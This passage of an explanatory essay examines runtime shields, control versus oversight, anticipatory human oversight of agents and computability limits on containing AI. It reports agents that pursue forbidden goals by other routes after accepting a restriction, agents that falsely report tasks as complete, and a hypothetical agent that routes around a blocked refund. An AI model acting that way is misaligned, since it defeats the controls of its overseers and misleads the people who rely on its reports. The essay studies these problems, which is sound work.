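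The difference matters in practice. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. At a hard limit, they could only reprogram the infusion or stop using the dose-checking software. About 4% of all infusions ran outside that software, where no limit applied. Similarly, a shield can't block a tool call that doesn't pass through the gateway.

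The study shows how little a limit restrains people who can dismiss it with a confirmation. The figures don't show that clinicians were wrong to override the alerts, because many alerts concern doses that are unusual but intended, and the data contain no information about individual patients. All the authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

A hard limit can only catch errors the pump can detect. ECLIPSE cites a hospital study by Husch and colleagues that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 delivering the wrong medication. The researchers estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. Even if its limits are clear, a pump with no link to the prescription receives too little feedback to detect that a normal dose is wrong for this patient.

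Manheim and Homewood conclude that such controls are impossible to design where the context changes or the scope of action is unrestricted, at least until someone can build reliable models of the wider world. They are hopeful about "limited and well-understood systems" but warn against relying on control or oversight for many future autonomous ones. A shop agent with a handful of tools is much more like the pump than an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs.

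### The inspector at the end of the line

Whether a rejection counts as control also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects defective products. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, the inspector exercises oversight, correcting the line's mistakes after they happen. If the two form a single system, the same rejection is control, because no defective product leaves that system.

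They say the choice belongs to management, which has to document how it supervises the system. The choice can also affect how people run the factory. A manager who thinks of the inspector as a separate safeguard might measure the line's defect rate on its own, while one who thinks of the line and the inspector as a single system might look only at what reaches customers.

A shield raises the same question. The language model has already written the refund call when the gateway rejects it, so the gateway is correcting a mistake if the system is just the model, but stopping the mistake from taking effect if the system includes the gateway. Manheim and Homewood favour the wider boundary in such cases, arguing that an external constraint on a system's output is best understood as a control built into the larger system in advance.

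The wider boundary, which includes the gateway, is also more natural for tool calls than for the factory, because a rejected refund call has moved no money, whereas a rejected product has already used up material and somebody has to scrap or repair it. But with this boundary, the claim of control covers the agent only as long as the gateway is part of the system. A company that connects the same model to its payment system by another route has built a different system, and has to make the case for control again.

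### Whether a shield is itself governance

Manheim and Homewood exclude governance from control, but every rule in a shield began as someone's decision. The shop's managers decided to send refunds to the original payment method, perhaps to prevent fraud, and the shield applies that decision thousands of times without further input from them. This makes the shield look like part of governance.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, keeps the two apart by distinguishing the goal from the mechanism. A governance objective is a goal such as accountability or fair treatment. A technical control puts some part of that goal into practice, and a runtime guardrail is a technical control that intervenes while the system runs. Koch's method rewrites each requirement as a list of seven items:

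κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is whoever is acting, x is the kind of action, r is the resource it affects and φ is the condition to check. The decision δ may be to allow, deny, rewrite or log the action, or to refer it to a human. The evidence that the control must leave behind is ε, and o is the person or department that answers for the control. A shield needs only the first five to work, but the evidence and the owner matter to the people who govern it.

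Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A requirement suits runtime enforcement if the rule is precise, a program can observe everything it needs to check the rule before the action, and a later review would come too late.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Main way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Check the vendor against a list before each order |
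| A human approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Hold the order until approval arrives |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Issue limited credentials, then check each action |
| Others can trace and replay every change the agent makes | Medium to high | Record actions as they happen and keep the records |
| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design the ranking carefully, audit it and let humans review exceptions |

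The last row shows why a shield can't be the whole of governance. A company could turn "fair" into a precise rule, such as a maximum share of orders per supplier, and enforce it perfectly, but the rule would be much narrower than the original goal. Conversely, Koch notes that an organization can satisfy a governance framework while its agents run without meaningful runtime controls. The paper offers a design method and a worked example, but Koch has not yet tested the method on real agents.

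Other researchers include governance in control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety engineering method that treats a whole organization, including its people, as a control structure. In this method, an accident happens when the structure fails to keep the system within its safety constraints, and the cause may be in governance or in a machine. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes ten layers of control for AI, from physical circuits up to regulation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a layer of the "safety and control infrastructure".

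The wider usage is better for investigating accidents. Suppose the shop changes its refund policy and nobody updates the shield, which then approves refunds that the shop no longer allows. The shield has worked as designed, so an investigator who looks only for a faulty mechanism will miss the cause.

The narrower usage makes it harder to present one kind of safeguard as another. A shop that blocks bad refunds but never reviews its records has control without oversight, while a shop with a review committee but no way to stop a refund has oversight without control. In a discussion of the blog post *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, Manheim hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening or may not be possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies a similar test to governance, arguing that it affects a running system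 only when it changes what a particular action may do, what evidence the action leaves, who can stop it and who must repair the damage.

On balance, the shield is control, and choosing its rules is governance. But Herman's definition refers to a capacity, and the shield has that capacity only on behalf of whoever can change the rules. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats setting an agent's constraints in advance as a phase of human oversight. Saying that a shield controls an agent therefore doesn't settle who is in control, and a shield enforces foolish or malicious rules as reliably as good ones.

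### Controllability as a goal of its own

Most work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means training models to follow human preferences and rules. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that this isn't enough. A deployed system must also be controllable, which means people must be able to interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and it should work normally when nobody is doing so. Sun also co-wrote AGENTSPEC, the rule language for agents.

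Li and colleagues list five properties of such a system. Higher-priority instructions must override the task (authority), and stopping the system must end the whole unsafe course of action (interruptibility). Control must also be binding during operation, last through long sessions and leave records that people can inspect. A shield provides binding control almost by definition. It doesn't automatically provide a way to interrupt the agent, because its rules are fixed before the session begins. An engineer could add one with a rule that blocks every tool call once the operator has pressed "stop".

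To test current agents, the researchers wrote 900 risky tasks, each with a safety condition. They gave the tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its model. The agent carried on despite the condition in 63% of cases. Two sets of safety add-ons lowered this only to 58% and 59%. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the rate was at least 90% with or without the add-ons. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden goal.

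Neither add-on was a shield that checks every tool call against a formal specification, so the experiment doesn't show that shields fail. It arguably supports using them, because the agents tended to treat a restriction as a preference expressed in conversation, and a gateway enforces the restriction however they interpret it. But the test also counted unsafe plans and usable instructions as failures, and a tool-call shield wouldn't block those.

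One of the three objections that Li and colleagues answer is that better alignment will eventually make models defer to people anyway. They reply that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability matters when the default is wrong or disputed. Another objection is that existing guardrails already provide control. Li and colleagues consider guardrails useful but too local, because an agent can accept one refusal and pursue the same goal by another route. This criticism applies fully to a gateway that judges each call separately, but less to shields that track history or look ahead.

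The remaining objection is that controls can block too much, add complexity and raise disputes over who may override the system. Li and colleagues accept this but argue that in high-risk settings losing control may be worse. That is plausible for an agent that moves money or runs code, but they have no measurements to support it. Their proposed architecture is a design goal that nobody has built in full.

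### Why robots have separate safety filters

Robotics offers a more practical reason to keep control outside the model. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) observe that engineers rarely trust a learned controller unconditionally if a mistake could injure someone. Engineers pair it with a safety filter, which has a simpler controller that they understand well as its backup.

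In this arrangement, the main controller can be as complex as the task demands, because the safety argument rests on the filter and the backup. Engineers can therefore replace the controller without redoing that argument. Pandya and colleagues likewise argue that one filter can protect several language models without access to their internal workings, which is a considerable advantage for a company that switches models every few months.

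The comparison with robots is weaker where the rules concern social behaviour. Ramnauth and colleagues built a system in which an "observer" model checks what another model is about to do, and used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They acknowledge that it gives no absolute guarantee, because its estimate of the situation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into exact criteria. A therapy system can't measure whether a remark will upset a child the way a robot arm's filter can measure the distance to a person's hand.

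### What blocking leaves unchanged

Critics can reply that blocking stops an act and leaves the disposition behind it intact. The Snake experiments support them.

Defenders can accept that a shield doesn't change an AI's disposition. A safety cage likewise protects people without changing how the industrial robot inside it behaves. Under the assumptions of the theorem for absolute shields, a bad disposition makes the system somewhat less efficient but no less safe.

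The disagreement therefore depends on how complete the specification and the model are. In the drone's grid world, the model includes every route to a crash, so the agent gains nothing by persisting. A language-model agent may have routes that no rule covers. If a shop agent is determined to compensate an angry customer but the refund is blocked, it could send a discount code instead, as long as no rule covers discount codes. The more gaps there are, the more safety depends on whether the agent looks for them, which is a matter of alignment.

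A shield that logs the calls it blocks can at least help people notice such an agent, because repeated attempts at variants of a forbidden action will show up in the log even though no harm has occurred. Somebody then has to read the log and decide whether to retrain or withdraw the agent, which is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's terms.

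## The case that humans control an agent by writing its rules in advance

If a human controls a shielded agent, they must do so by writing and revising its rules. Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux defend a version of this view in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They doubt that anyone can supervise a busy agent just by watching it. They argue that a person can still govern the agent by writing down beforehand what it may do and why, then revising that document based on what the agent does.

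In their example, the head of a research group hands her work correspondence to a secretary agent, which sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. The people writing to her include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and she owes them different degrees of confidentiality.

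### Too many actions to check, and too late to check the total

If the group leader approved every message before it went out, she would be making dozens of decisions an hour, which is the work she wanted to hand over. She would probably also do it badly, because people who monitor automation for long periods lose concentration and get used to anomalies.

Alternatively, the group leader could let the agent run and review the week's totals on Friday. Baum and colleagues consider this too coarse, and too late for harms that only show up as a pattern. Suppose the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent keeps declining their supervision meetings in favor of older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The group leader considers mentoring central to her job and would object if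 she saw the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time with some justification for that particular case, until confidential work is circulating widely.

A shield that judges each tool call separately would miss both patterns. One that tracks history could stop an agent from forwarding a manuscript a third time, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule.

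Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two ways a human can stay involved. She acts as a gate if the system can't produce an output without her, and as a switch if the system runs by default but she can intervene. She can intervene while watching live, after a periodic review, or in advance by setting limits. For example, a car's emergency braking works too fast for the driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still shapes what it does.

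Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a live system in a particular setting and, most importantly, that the human be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. These conditions keep the definition from counting all engineering as human control, since every design decision shapes what a system does later. Under this test, a choice that nobody can revisit is just design, so a shield permanently built into a circuit gives nobody ongoing control. The shop's refund rules give the shop ongoing control if somebody there looks at the results and can change the rules.

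In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the approach combines control (the enforced limits) with oversight (the inspections that lead to new limits).

### The normative agenda

The group leader writes a document that Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which overlap in practice. The last column gives examples.

| Content | What it covers | Possible entry for the secretary agent |
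|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and which goal has priority | Keep the calendar workable, but protect time for students |
| Authorization boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when no rule settles the case | Mentoring, and the group's standing with collaborators |
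| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask | An unfamiliar kind of request, or a run of refusals to students |

The escalation triggers bring back live review, but only in situations the group leader has chosen. Her agenda therefore supplements the older kinds of supervision.

Much of what she has to specify comes with her job. Her institution has confidentiality rules, and she has a duty to make time for the students she supervises. A human secretary would learn most of this through training and conversation, and could be asked whether they understood why something mattered. An AI agent has had no such professional training, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves afterwards. She therefore has to state explicitly what she could leave unsaid with a person.

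A shield can enforce only part of this. Authorization boundaries and some triggers can be written as conditions that a program checks. Considerations are harder to encode because they hold by default but have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such exceptions in advance. They reject even a closed list of rules that happens to give the right answer in every case, because it doesn't record the reasons behind the rules.

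The agenda can keep the reasons even though a shield must allow or block each call when it is made. The shield enforces whatever currently follows from those reasons.

### Through specification, action and inspection

The group leader's work has three phases. In the first, which Baum and colleagues call "specification", she writes down the purposes, limits and commitments she can think of, and perhaps tests them on simulated correspondence. At this stage the agenda may be ordinary prose with no formal logic. In the second phase, the agent acts, and she steps in only when a trigger fires. In the third, she compares the record of the agent's actions with the agenda.

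During inspection, she notices how many students the agent has turned away. She had never written that mentoring outranks an interview because she hadn't realized she was assuming it. From the forwarded manuscripts, she learns that she wants stricter confidentiality than her institution requires. In other cases, the agenda didn't rank two conflicting commitments, and she learns from her reaction to the agent's choice what she thinks, or that she is unsure. Students and collaborators may also raise objections she hadn't considered. She then revises the agenda for the next round.

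Some rounds take place within a session, others at the end of a day or when her job changes. The software must produce justifications that humans can read, and a revision must take effect before the next inspection without retraining the whole agent. Shields for tool calls can be revised quickly because an operator only has to change a rule. A shield computed from an environment model may take hours to recompute, as one did on Könighofer and colleagues' notebook computer.

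The procedure has a weakness similar to the one its proponents find in periodic review. Inspection reveals a missing rule only after something has gone wrong without it. By then, she can make up the week of supervision some students missed, but she can't recall the manuscript from other people's inboxes. Simulation and frequent inspections reduce the problem, but the agenda protects best against harms that are familiar or reversible.

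### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical basis for the proposal is "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

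Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that this human needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not humidity. In the same sense, a person who always takes the higher-paying job tracks money, even if they say they choose jobs they love.

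The reasons a system should track can be near (proximal) or distant (distal). A near reason bears on one act, such as braking for a pedestrian. A distant reason is a plan, value or commitment that covers many acts. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield perfectly and still fail its owner, who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent fails in the same way when it gives good reasons for each refusal but neglects the students. Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way to put distant reasons into a form an agent can follow.

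A shield on its own tracks rules but not the reasons for them. Suppose the shop limits where refunds can go in order to prevent fraud, and thieves then learn to exploit gift cards. A different rule would now prevent fraud better, but the shield's decisions stay the same until somebody changes it. In the meantime, keeping the agent's behaviour in line with the managers' purpose depends entirely on the people who inspect the results.

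### GRACE, a design that keeps the reasons

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose an architecture that stores reasons as well as rules. Baum is one of the authors. GRACE separates the question of what an agent may do from the question of what would best achieve its goal, and divides the work among four parts:

1. A moral module looks for morally relevant facts in the situation and derives the permitted types of action, such as "protect this information".
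2. A decision module, which contains the original AI agent, chooses a concrete action that serves its goal and belongs to a permitted type.
3. A guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't fit.
4. A moral advisor, who may be a human overseer or a committee, objects to particular decisions and gives reasons, which the moral module uses to correct its rules.

The moral module uses a "reason theory" ⟨R, D, <⟩. R is a set of facts that can count as reasons, D contains default rules that lead from those facts to types of action, and < ranks the rules for when they conflict. Unlike an ordinary prohibition, a default can be overridden by a higher-ranked one in one case and still apply in the next.

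The paper's worked example is a hypothetical therapy assistant, which it expressly does not recommend building yet. The assistant starts with two default rules, one to protect private information and a higher-ranked one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant does nothing, and the guard allows this after confirming that it discloses no private information.

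The advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks whether reporting was among the permitted types. It wasn't, so the mistake was in the rules, not in the decision module or the guard. The module adds a third default, that foreseeable harm calls for a report, and ranks it above privacy.

In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. This request conflicts with the duty to report, and neither is ranked above the other. The moral module permits acting on either one, and the decision module chooses between them. If it chooses to call, the guard can still reject a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service.

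The example is a good argument for recording reasons, because a single objection corrects every later case of the same kind. But the first patient gets no help, and what happens to the second depends on the part of the system that nobody can verify, since the guard would accept either choice. An obvious remedy would be an escalation trigger that refers unresolved conflicts to a human, if a human could respond in time.

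### What exists so far

Much of this is still a proposal. In a master's thesis from Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an early version for a simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge. The agent has to deliver a package without pushing anyone off the bridge, and must interrupt the delivery to rescue people who have fallen into the water. A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people, but the agent has to learn how to carry out a rescue.

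In the first tests, the agent learned moral rules from feedback on individual cases and followed those rules. But the "moral judge" that gave the feedback was a rule-based program, so the tests didn't show whether a person could do that job.

Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are still developing the full software, and they leave a method for deriving the guard automatically from the moral rules to future work. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and how reliably agents follow it. They also plan a study with real human overseers, which they connect directly to anticipatory oversight. Until that study is done, the claim that a busy person can govern an agent by revising its agenda rests on argument and invented examples.

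### Why the person who wrote the rules must answer

Many philosophers worry that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap". When an AI system causes harm, perhaps nobody controlled or foresaw what it did, so nobody seems responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there are usually too many responsible people, if responsibility means having to answer for something rather than deserving blame for it.

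Under his principle of "strict moral answerability", a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

The central example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He was careful, so nobody should blame him. But if he dismissed the death as an accident that had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the child's parents with contempt. Kiener concludes that the parents are entitled to an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and couldn't have prevented the death. Strict liability in law is harsher, because a defendant can be convicted or made to pay however careful they were.

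The supporting argument, from the legal philosopher John Gardner, is that if someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. Likewise, after an accident, the driver's reason to avoid hitting people remains as a reason to explain himself and acknowledge his part in it.

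Kiener offers this argument as the best explanation of such cases and admits that it isn't conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver owes the parents an explanation and still deny that he is responsible for the death. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear what need any other kind of responsibility would meet, though victims who want compensation may disagree.

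The philosopher David Shoemaker raises a more specific objection. He argues that people answer for harms that reflect their judgment, and that a careful driver who hits a child has nothing to reconsider. The driver couldn't see the danger coming, so he had no opportunity to respond to it. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to avoid the child at that moment, but he had a chance earlier to take precautions against hitting people, and taking precautions is itself a response to the danger.

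The agenda is the group leader's precaution. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way that nothing in the agent's record had suggested. If the draft's author demands an answer, the group leader might justify the agenda as it stood, or concede a gap that nobody could reasonably have expected her to notice. She might also show that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. Otherwise, she can acknowledge what happened and apologize. She is exposed to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

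Other people may have to answer as well. Kiener describes a car that crashes because its software speeds up when it detects a gap in the fog and its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with poor grip. Neither factor alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner must both answer, and one's involvement doesn't excuse the other. In a real project, testers, regulators, designers and consultants might also have to answer. Kiener sees a dilemma, because questioning all of them is impractical and picking a few is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic and call it a tractable governance problem.

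### Four ways the arrangement can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where they arise in the process. The provider is whoever supplies the agent and the mechanism meant to bind it to the agenda.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out or misstates something that the group leader's role required | The group leader |
| Translation | The mechanism doesn't put the agenda into a form that the agent can follow | The provider |
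| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda and nothing stops it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's record with the agenda | The group leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

They treat harm as a separate case when it occurs despite a reasonable agenda, working software and careful inspection. Strict answerability matters most in that case, because no one is at fault.

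The theorem for absolute shields rules out one of the four, compliance failure, and only for the rules in the shield. It can't show that the group leader forgot about mentoring or that nobody has opened the log since March.

In Kamath and colleagues' online shop, the formal version of the gift-card rule drops the word "existing", which is a translation failure. According to the table, the provider should answer for the difference. That is less convincing if the shop's own staff wrote the rule in plain English, had a vendor's model turn it into code, and approved the result. Whatever the law says about their duties, both may have to answer, because the vendor supplied a faulty translation and the shop had a chance to catch it.

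### When nobody could have foreseen the case

This view is hardest to defend when a careful rule-writer could not have anticipated the harm. Two group leaders might write equally good agendas, but only one leader's agent meets a bizarre case. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't remove this kind of moral luck. Under their approach, the luck is in whether the agenda covers what comes up, rather than in whether the agent acts well. One worry is that people will treat the gap in the unlucky leader's agenda as negligence.

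They reply that both leaders are answerable for whatever happens within their roles. Luck affects only what kind of answer they can give, since the unlucky leader has an excuse. This separates bad luck from fault in principle. In practice, the need for a missing rule looks obvious once a document has leaked, so the unlucky leader would need a record of what she knew when she wrote the agenda.

The appeal to earlier precautions is less secure, because it depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Suppose a rival works out from the times of the group leader's meetings which company she is negotiating with. This is a familiar type of harm if it is described as a breach of confidentiality, and she had every opportunity to guard against it, but she had never thought of disclosure through meeting times. *Could've known better* (Greenberg 2024) identifies a related ambiguity: whether someone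 could have taken precautions against a risk they were unaware of depends on the scope of "could". The group leader had the means to hide her meeting times but, given what she knew, no particular reason to use them. The reply works if the broad description is the right one, but it needs an argument for that.

Even if she must answer for the outcome, that doesn't show that writing rules gave her control over a case they didn't cover. The agent didn't respond to her wish for confidentiality, because nothing in the agenda connected that wish with meeting times. The tracing condition may hold, since the deployment leads back to her, but the tracking condition fails. Strict answerability then determines who must explain what happened after control has failed.

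Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A duty to explain probably meets this standard even in the unforeseen case, because it requires little of her, but blame would not. Her authority may also be limited because, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, an employer or funder may dictate parts of the agenda. She then has to defend rules she didn't choose.

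They also consider the objection that the paperwork creates an illusion of control. An organization could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file reports without changing anything the agent does. They answer that a genuine agenda includes reasons, that a genuine inspection covers patterns across many actions, and that people who merely follow the procedure are still accountable. They claim only that these features make an empty ritual easier to recognize. This is fair, although accountability applies only after somebody has been harmed. A simpler check would be whether an inspection has ever changed the agenda.

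An unforeseen case can defeat that check too. A sincere group leader who revises her agenda every week may feel and appear fully in control until the agent does something that none of her revisions addressed. She has good reason to be confident about the kinds of cases she has inspected, but not about everything the agent might do.

The account of responsibility also covers only one human principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Extending it to institutions or to several people who share oversight needs more work, according to the paper. This limit matters for the shop because, at most companies that put a shield around an agent, managers, engineers and a vendor all shape the rules.

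Baum and colleagues don't claim that today's systems meet their conditions. They cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents to find weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that a task was complete when it wasn't, which would mislead any inspector who relied on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and current technology can't support it, organizations should postpone deploying them.

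## The case that no specification covers an open-ended system

A revised agenda protects against the next case of the same kind. Sceptics doubt that this is enough for an open-ended agent, such as one that browses the web and writes and runs its own programs, because it can cause harm in more ways than anyone can list. They argue that no program could check for every kind of harm in advance, and that nobody could build an environment model that includes them all.

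### Why no program can detect all harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021), gives the best-known version of the mathematical argument. They start with a generous assumption, that somebody has written a perfectly reliable set of rules for keeping humans from harm in a precise programming language. They then ask whether a program could apply those rules.

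The argument uses a hypothetical function Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and its input D, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. The function must always finish and always be right. A containment system would call Harm first and run R on D only if the answer was "false".

The proof that no such function exists relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

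1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without any contact with the outside world and then does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it causes harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so no program can compute Harm.

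Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could run any program on any input, and conclude that no procedure can decide whether to contain it. They add that this limit isn't specific to harm. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem applies to what a program does and not to how it is written. It is still possible, for example, to check whether a program is under a hundred lines long.

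The proof is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself considers powerful AI impossible to contain, points out that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem. An algorithm can answer correctly for some inputs but must give a wrong answer or none for infinitely many others.

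Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence can't be restricted in this way if people want its help with epidemics or poverty. They also admit that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are, for practical purposes, confident that none will start a nuclear war. They think computability theory can't settle whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence.

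### Why a check may take too long

Even if a check is possible in principle, it may take too long. In a list of results from computer science, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, includes these:

| What to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether a system satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Whether a common kind of neural network has a simple property | NP-complete |
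| Whether a sufficiently flexible learned policy meets a strict safety requirement | coNP-complete |
| Whether a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, has a simple property | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Whether a system that can run any program has a given alignment property | Undecidable |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Given the right evidence, a program can quickly confirm a "yes" answer to a problem in NP or a "no" answer to a problem in coNP. PSPACE allows a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, while EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

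The coNP result comes from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which turns a logical formula into a learned policy that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its variables' values. A single unsafe input refutes safety, but confirming safety by brute force requires trying every combination. With 300 true-or-false variables, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

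Yao concludes that the cost of checking grows exponentially as systems become more capable. That doesn't follow from coNP-completeness alone, since a faster method than brute force might exist. Computer scientists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to fill this gap. It holds that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Checking could still be far too slow, because a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still be impractical. Neither the undecidability results nor the result for transformers depended on the hypothesis.

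Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Most of them also concern verifying the AI itself, which a shield never has to do. A shield's designer has to analyse a model of the environment, and the row on temporal logic is the closest to that task. For a simple safety property, the main difficulty in that analysis is the size of realistic models.

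### What a shield can do instead

A shield checks individual actions, whereas Harm has to evaluate whole programs. The proof for absolute shields holds for any agent, so it applies despite one of Gumbau Mezquita's main results, that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will remain safe after it next changes its own code. A drone's software can rewrite itself repeatedly without changing where the buildings are, so the shield still works as long as the drone can't rewrite the shield too.

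Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, and that every supervisor would therefore need its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to understand the agent, but a program can check that a refund goes to the original payment method without understanding the agent that requested it.

The halting problem arises again when an action starts a program. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a script it has just written. A shield that tried to predict everything the script might do would have to compute Harm. The shield could instead let the script run in a closed environment and check each attempt to open a file or contact a server, just as it checks tool calls. It could also stop the script after a fixed number of steps. Whether a program does something forbidden within its first million steps is decidable, because another program can run it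 for that many steps and check each one.

A shield can also refuse whatever it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no checker for highly capable systems can be sound (it never approves anything unsafe), complete (it approves everything safe) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time) at once. A shield that refuses whatever it can't prove safe gives up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes shielding and similar methods as structural sacrifices, but some of those sacrifices are small.

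The theorem does show that a checker that always answers and never approves a harmful program must wrongly refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only finitely many, an engineer could add a list of those exceptions, and the checker would always be right, which is impossible. But the refused programs might all be ones that nobody would ever want to run, so the theorem doesn't show how much useful work the agent would lose.

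A shield can restrict an agent heavily even in a small world. On Heck and colleagues' drone map, the absolute shield blocked most of the agent's choices. Machines that move continuously through space are harder to shield. In their survey of runtime enforcement, Könighofer and colleagues explain that finding the most permissive enforcer for such systems is undecidable in general. Engineers get around this by simplifying the physics or setting stricter limits than necessary. One method describes the edge of the safe region with linear functions, which are easy to compute but exclude some safe actions.

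The most permissive set of rules can be hard to find even when the model is small and completely known. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers rules that permit several actions in each state, where some actions are more valuable to permit than others. Finding the safe rules with the highest total value is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing permissions is similar when each one uses up part of a shared allowance.

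Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that fixed rules for language-model agents either let through attacks that manipulate the context or block legitimate requests. For example, either a supplier or a thief could email a company to ask that it pay the supplier's invoices into a new bank account. If the two emails are identical, a rule based only on the email has to treat them the same way. A shield could tell them apart by checking with the supplier through another channel, but people would have to build and staff that channel.

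The computational argument therefore doesn't rule out shields, but it does imply that an open-ended agent with a sound shield will sometimes have to stop or ask for help when it was doing nothing wrong. Whether people would accept that depends on how often it happens and on whether the shield's definition of "safe" matches what is actually safe.

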